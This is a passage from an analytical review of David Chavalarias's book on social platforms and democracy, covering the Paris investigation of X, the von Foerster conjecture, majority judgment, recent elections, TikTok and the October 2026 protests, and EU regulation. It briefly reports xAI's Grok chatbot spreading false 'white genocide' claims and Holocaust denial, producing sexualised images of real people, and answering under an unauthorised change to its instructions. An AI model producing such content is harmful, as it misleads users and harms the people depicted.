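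Schuh's main concern is Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. Users ask it about history and current events, and xAI can adjust the answers to fit an ideology. Schuh cites Grok's false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust denial. He concludes that platforms now control public discourse more than they sell social influence.

If he is right, part of the book's diagnosis needs changing. Chavalarias traces the harm to a commercial motive, but an owner with political aims may accept a loss of advertising, and reforming the business model would not stop him. The Grok episodes are better evidence that an owner could steer a platform for political ends than that one has done so. In May 2025, xAI blamed Grok's remarks about South Africa on an unauthorised change to its instructions. Someone with access could therefore steer its answers, but this does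 not establish that Musk ordered the change. Similarly, the audits of X's feed found an advantage for right-leaning posts but could not show that anyone intended it.

On 13 October 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Barrot also warned of foreign interference in the 2027 presidential election. Musk had recently described immigration as a gradual invasion in a post to his 241.5 million followers.

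Barrot made an accusation, and his government has its own quarrel with Musk. An owner who posts under his own name also isn't hiding his identity. By the standard of the 2017 cases, his posts would count as manipulation if he secretly had the software show them to people who would not otherwise see them. X's internal records would be the best evidence of that.

### The criminal investigation of X

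French prosecutors have been trying to obtain such records. On 12 January 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes both. Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from Macron's party, complained of a narrower range of voices, unexplained changes to the algorithm and Musk's personal interventions. A senior cybersecurity official reported a major change to the algorithm and a surge of hateful political content.

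After consulting French researchers and public institutions, the prosecutors assigned the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, on 9 July 2025. They named two suspected offences: altering the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group. ThePrint reported that the offences carry sentences of up to ten years.

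On 21 July, X refused to cooperate with the investigation and called it politically motivated. It said the prosecutors wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts, and Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi would analyse them. X accused both men of "open hostility", according to Daily Maverick's *Musk's X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe* (2025). It cited Chavalarias's HelloQuitteX campaign, which it called "Escape X", as evidence against him.

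Panahi, who worked with Chavalarias on the 2017 study and the simulation, denied involvement in the investigation. He said X had named him by mistake because of this earlier research, and that the research had no hostile intent towards the company. He threatened to sue for defamation if he received hate speech as a result of being named. Chavalarias did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Belanger (2025), in *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*, points to another apparent error in X's account, which blamed Bothorel alone for an investigation that began with two reports.

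X alleges that the prosecutors chose Chavalarias as an expert. The prosecutors' July statement mentions contributions from French researchers but names nobody. If they did choose him, X had a reasonable objection, because someone who helps people leave a platform should not be the only expert to judge whether it broke the law. The obvious remedy would have been to appoint other experts as well, but X withheld the data altogether.

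The investigation then expanded, mostly into matters that have little to do with ranking. In November 2025 prosecutors began looking into posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and in January 2026 into Grok-generated sexualised images of real people. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. X denied any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack". Prosecutors had summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither appeared.

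On 6 May 2026 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to the Parquet de Paris (2026). This status, *mise en examen*, requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. It is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial.

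The prosecutors now list nine suspected offences, including complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, unlawful collection of personal data and denial of crimes against humanity. Only one, falsifying the operation of a data-processing system, clearly matches the original suspicion about the algorithm. Foreign interference is not on the list. A court could therefore convict X of several offences without deciding whether anyone had manipulated its ranking.

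Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that in late August 2026 Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a book due out on 2 September, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The prosecutors' statements of July 2025 and May 2026 list suspected offences but describe no evidence about how X's algorithm works.

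## Whether democracy can last, and the proposed remedies

Near the end of the book, Chavalarias extends his argument from the damage platforms do to elections to whether democracy can survive. He argues that worldwide systems for managing social data and selling social influence stabilise totalitarian states and destabilise democracies (p. 172 of the 2025 printing, quoted by Schuh). He concludes that, as things stand, democracies can only be passing stages on the way to illiberal democracy, which keeps elections but weakens the checks on those in power, or even to totalitarian rule. He calls this a conjecture, and it assumes that the digital economy stays as it is. It has no deadline, so a democracy that survives another ten years does not refute it.

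### The von Foerster–Dupuy conjecture

The theory behind the claim comes from a talk Heinz von Foerster gave at a seminar in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in 1976. Von Foerster founded second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their own observers. He called relations between people "trivial" to the extent that someone who knows how everyone else behaves would learn little from watching one more person, for instance because they all copy one another. He conjectured that the more trivial the relations are, the more the group will seem to its members to follow its own course, outside their control, even though an outside observer will find it easier to model. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later wrote the idea down and named it after von Foerster.

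Chavalarias applied it to the web in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (2015), seven years before the book. He argued that recommender systems make relations more trivial because they lead people to act on what others have done. He illustrated the consequences with a process called a Pólya urn. Two social networks, A and B, open on the same day with identical features and one user each. At each step, a user picked at random from the two networks combined invites a newcomer, who always accepts. If A has *a* of the *N* users so far, the next person joins A with probability *a*/*N*.

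A's market share fluctuates at first and then settles, at about 80% in the simulation he shows. A second run would settle at a different share, and every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Users who saw a steady 80% would probably conclude that A was the better network, although the two are identical. This is path dependence, in which early accidents narrow what can happen later.

The same process shows why early moves matter so much. Suppose someone adds three fake users to network A, and these users invite newcomers just as real ones do. Without the fake users, each network has a 50% chance of ending up larger than the other.

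| Users on each network when the three fake users join A | Chance that A ends up larger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 500 | 54% |

Chavalarias told CNRS News that path dependence gives enormous power to anyone who can act on a social system from the start. He also said that platforms earn money by forecasting behaviour, and that forecasts improve when people influence one another more. This gives platforms a reason to become more "social", he argued, which makes human groups less stable. In another passage of the book that Schuh quotes, he writes that polarised populations are more predictable, and therefore more profitable, because the lines between groups are so clear.

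### How far the proof reaches

In the same interview Chavalarias called the conjecture "one of the first theorems in the social sciences". Moshe Koppel, Henri Atlan and Dupuy formalised it and proved it with information theory in *Von-foerster's conjecture* (1987). Their proof concerns probabilistic automata, abstract machines that move from one state to another with given probabilities. It applies to a society only as far as people behave like those machines, which no theorem can establish.

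The best evidence about people comes from an experiment with music. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 participants choose among songs they had never heard. Only some could see how often others had downloaded each song. The team ran several copies of the market to see whether the same songs would become popular in each. When it displayed other people's choices more prominently, the songs' success became more unequal and varied more from one copy to another. In 2010, Paul Ormerod and Kristin Glass reanalysed the data from the position of an observer who sees every download. When social influence was strong, they could predict the final result from a small part of the download history.

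Together the two studies match both halves of the conjecture, as Chavalarias says. But Salganik and colleagues also found that quality limited the effect of influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed participants false download counts, which is close to astroturfing. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best ones recovered in the long run. The deception also reduced total downloads.

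An election differs from this market because voters hear from opponents, can change their minds before polling day and have known some of the candidates for years. Chavalarias himself limits the theory in the 2015 paper, writing that social prediction works only for activities trivial enough to be immune to change. He adds that watching a society changes it, as when Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance led people to behave differently online.

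There is also a gap between the conjecture and the claim on p. 172, because nothing in von Foerster's idea distinguishes a democracy from a dictatorship. A mass movement that nobody controls could bring down either, and the 2015 paper lists the Arab revolutions of 2011 among the collective behaviours that digital technology had helped to make possible. Chavalarias needs a further premise to show that democracies are more vulnerable. He supplied one under oath in March 2026, when he testified that democracies go where public opinion takes them, so anyone who can influence opinion has power over them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 3*, 2026). A totalitarian government can censor the networks and has no free election to lose. This is a reasonable argument, but the dependence on opinion also allows a democracy to remove a government that threatens it. The theorem is also about predicting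 where a crowd will go, which is easier than steering it.

### The two-round vote and majority judgment

Chavalarias thinks the two-round presidential election makes France especially vulnerable, because supporters of the eliminated candidates, embittered by a negative campaign, may not vote in the runoff.

Suppose 100 people choose between a radical, a left-winger and a centrist. The table shows their first-round votes and the grades they would give if asked to rate every candidate as Good, Acceptable, Poor or Reject.

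| Candidate | First-round votes | Grades | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 40 | 40 Good, 60 Reject | Reject |
| Left-winger | 31 | 31 Good, 29 Poor, 40 Reject | Poor |
| Centrist | 29 | 29 Good, 31 Acceptable, 40 Poor | Acceptable |

The radical and the left-winger reach the second round. If everyone votes again, the centrist's 29 supporters reluctantly choose the left-winger, who wins by 60 to 40. If 21 of them stay at home, the radical wins by 40 to 39, although 60 of the 100 voters reject him.

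Under majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised, voters grade all the candidates in a single round and the best median grade wins. Here the winner is the centrist, who came last under the other system. Abstention could still change the result, because if the same 21 people stayed at home, the radical's 40 "Good" grades would be a majority of the remaining 79 ballots and he would win. But those 21 people would have much less reason to stay at home, because their own candidate would still be in the race. Chavalarias says the method makes it impossible to elect someone whom the majority rejects. That is true of the people who vote, unless a majority of them rejects every candidate.

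In 2008, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover raised the serious objection that people can defeat their favourite by turning out to vote. Suppose three voters all grade Anne Acceptable, and grade Bruno Good, Poor and Reject respectively. Anne wins, since her median is Acceptable and Bruno's is Poor. Two more voters arrive who grade Anne Excellent and Bruno Good. Anne's median is still Acceptable, but Bruno's rises to Good, so he wins because two people who preferred Anne voted. It is uncertain how often this would happen among millions of voters, but such a result would be hard to explain to the losing side.

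Chavalarias said that a widely rejected candidate could win with 20 to 30% of ballots. He presumably meant 20 to 30% of registered voters, since the winner of a runoff needs more than half of the valid votes. In France's actual 2022 runoff, Le Pen received the votes of 27% of registered voters and lost to Macron by 41.5% to 58.5% of valid votes. For her to win with the same votes, almost 5.5 million of Macron's 18.8 million voters would have had to stay at home, raising abstention from 28% to about 39%.

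### Elections since the book appeared

Macron's victory is compatible with the p. 172 claim, which sets no date, but doesn't support it. The 2024 French parliamentary election bears more directly on the reasoning. Le Pen's party and its allies came first in the opening round with about 33% of the vote. Before the second round, more than 200 candidates of the left and centre withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against them. Turnout stayed at about 67%, and Le Pen's alliance finished third in seats. The rules differ from those of a presidential election, because more than two candidates can reach the second round and some can then withdraw. Still, the result counts against the idea that a polarised electorate will fail to unite against a candidate it rejects.

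In 2022, Chavalarias named Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Viktor Orbán in Hungary as populists who benefited from weak institutions and networks that could be manipulated. Bolsonaro lost the presidency that October, by 49.1% to 50.9%. His supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023, and in September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. The riot fits the book's warnings about what false beliefs can lead to. The defeat and conviction are evidence against an irreversible decline, since Brazil's elections and courts continued to work.

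Hungary is the harder case for Chavalarias. Orbán won a fourth consecutive term in April 2022, a few weeks after the book came out, with two-thirds of the seats. Four years later he lost to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party also won a two-thirds majority. Hungary, which had become the standard example of an illiberal democracy, had changed its government by voting. Magyar had built much of his following on Facebook, so social networks helped to unsettle an illiberal government. Chavalarias could reply that he regards only totalitarian regimes as fully stable, and his sentence allows that reading, but Hungary would still have moved in the opposite direction from the one he predicted.

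The strongest support for the mechanism comes from Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few pollsters had taken seriously, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days before the runoff. The crowded first round, sudden rise and faked popularity fit the book's argument. But the documents did not establish how many votes the campaign had moved, and the Romanian news site Snoop reported that a governing party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

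Romania barred Călin Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round, then lost to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. Turnout rose from 53% to 65% between the rounds, whereas Chavalarias's scenario requires it to fall. The annulled vote is therefore relevant to his account of how elections become vulnerable, but Romania's democracy recovered in the repeat. Cancelling an election is a drastic way to achieve that, and courts elsewhere could misuse the precedent.

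The 2027 French presidential election has not taken place, so it cannot test anything yet. In an Odoxa poll published in November 2025, Jordan Bardella, the president of Le Pen's party, beat every opponent tested in a runoff. If he won that way, he would have a majority of the votes, so the flaw in the voting system would not explain his victory. Some voters are already trying to influence recommender systems themselves. Loupia (2026) writes in *Présidentielle 2027* that French internet users report blocking far-right accounts by the million, without knowing how this affects the algorithms. They borrowed the method from André Janones, a Brazilian politician who campaigned for Lula against Bolsonaro.

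### TikTok and the protests of October 2026

The conjecture also implies that networks should make collective movements larger and more sudden. France had two such movements in autumn 2026. School pupils blockaded several hundred lycées on 1 and 2 October, and between 550,000 and 800,000 people demonstrated on 17 October, with serious clashes. On 22 October the prime minister asked telecoms operators to prepare to suspend TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat on 24 October, according to CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *TikTok a-t-il vraiment attisé les violences ?* (2026). The government did not carry out the suspension.

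Benjamin Guinaudeau, Isabelle Guinaudeau and Hugo Subtil examined the case for a ban in *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), a note for the French economic research centre CEPREMAP. They analysed 964,000 public videos about the protests, posted from France between 1 September and 29 October, with 16 billion views in total. Before 17 October, instructions on where and when to gather received 7.5 million views, while explicit calls to violence received about 100,000. Videos showing violence accounted for 14% of all views, compared with 32% for videos about the protesters' demands and 31% for humorous ones. Under the violent videos, 20.6% of comments condemned the acts and 2.2% celebrated them.

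These results do not fit a simple version of algorithmic negativity bias. Videos showing violence got 34% fewer views than the same account's other videos when posted by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, but 40% more when posted by news media. News media posted 1.6% of the videos but received 56% of the views of violent ones, which supports Schuh's complaint that the book neglects how networks and other media work together. The team also found no sign of large-scale foreign interference.

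The study provides less evidence on whether TikTok produced the protests. TikTok for Science's English summary, *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026), reports that views peaked on the days of the events, at 1.7 billion on 1 October and 2.2 billion on 17 October, so most of that audience was watching a movement already under way. But calls on TikTok in September had helped to relaunch "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything"), one of the movements involved, and 7.5 million views is plenty to publicise a meeting place. *Ce que la mobilisation lycéenne fait des réseaux sociaux* (Demory, 2026) describes pupils using TikTok, Instagram and messaging apps to share advice, practical methods and calls to blockade. The pupils also had grievances that algorithms did not create, and 92% of people aged 16 to 20 in a separate CEPREMAP survey considered the demands justified.

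A platform that makes organising easier may help protests form faster and grow larger without determining what they are about, which is compatible with the conjecture. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to know what TikTok recommended to each user and what people wrote in private messages. The team had neither kind of data and is now asking users to donate their viewing histories.

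The government's response may matter more for the claim on p. 172 than the videos do. On 27 October the Senate voted 219 to 115 to let officials order platforms to remove, within 24 hours, posts likely to cause serious public disorder. *Blocage des réseaux sociaux* (Kloetzli, 2026) explains that platforms that refuse could be blocked entirely. The Communist senator Fabien Gay warned that an authoritarian government could use the power to control social movements. Fear of platforms can thus lead a democracy to adopt illiberal tools, and these can lead to illiberal rule even if the platforms haven't changed anyone's opinion.

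### Auditing the platforms

The book's 18 measures range from individual habits to changes in the law. In CNRS News, Chavalarias singled out two collective measures: majority judgment and a law against "the violation of democracy". Under this law, a special authority could audit the algorithms of any platform large enough to undermine social cohesion, and could impose changes.

The European Union adopted a similar measure, the Digital Services Act, seven months after the book appeared. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and to undergo an independent audit every year. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The main difference from Chavalarias's proposal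 is that each platform hires and pays its own auditor, although the Commission can also investigate platforms itself.

Chavalarias told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that publishing an algorithm, as X has done at various times, is not enough for a real audit, because the algorithm's effects depend on its parameters. He compared it to publishing a tax formula without the rates, which would not show whether the system favoured the rich. He said auditors also need to see the algorithm's inputs and outputs, to check that the platform is running the algorithm it published. He said he had requested such data without success.

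The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Chavalarias also complains about obstructed access, so the law does cover that problem. None of the three violations concerns how ranking affects elections. The Commission opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian election in December 2024, and in January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to the platform's recommender system.

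Chavalarias doubts that fines will work. He told the inquiry that some companies break the law because they expect to earn more than the penalty, and others because they hope to change public opinion, and then the government, before the penalty arrives. The second strategy would defeat any regulator that takes years to reach a decision. French senators have proposed using criminal law as well. Sénat (2026) recommends rewriting the offence of falsifying a data-processing system so that prosecutors can use it more easily against managers who manipulate their own platforms. The same offence features in the Paris investigation of X.

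### Voting reform and leaving X

Majority judgment has made little progress in national politics, and France still elects its president in two rounds. The method's largest French trial came just before the book, in January 2022, when about 390,000 people used it in the Primaire populaire, an unofficial primary meant to unite the left. Christiane Taubira, a former justice minister, was the clear winner, but the other main candidates of the left ignored the result. She withdrew in March because she could not collect the 500 endorsements from elected officials that the law requires.

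Chavalarias has put more of his own effort into moving people to open networks, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, whose design lets users change provider without losing their audience. HelloQuitteX invited people to leave X on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. It uses Open Portability, a tool developed by Chavalarias's team at the CNRS, to help them keep their contacts. Losing contacts is a real obstacle to leaving. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) cites research showing that existing social ties shaped the earlier migration from Twitter to Mastodon.

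HelloQuitteX may account for some of the growth of open networks, but user totals don't show how much, or how many people still use X as well. Bluesky grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, before HelloQuitteX's departure day. In March 2026 Robin Berjon, who is helping to build a European open network called Eurosky, told the National Assembly inquiry that this kind of infrastructure had 43 million users. Facebook, by comparison, has about 3 billion.

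Moving also solves only part of the problem the book describes. Users escape X's ranking and its owner, but the tool is designed to bring their contacts along, so any echo chamber they were in would move too. If mostly people of one political leaning leave, both networks could become more uniform than before. The 2015 paper had suggested a different reform, in which recommender systems rely on people whom users know in real life. Users would often be connected to these people through work, family or neighbourhood rather than shared opinions.
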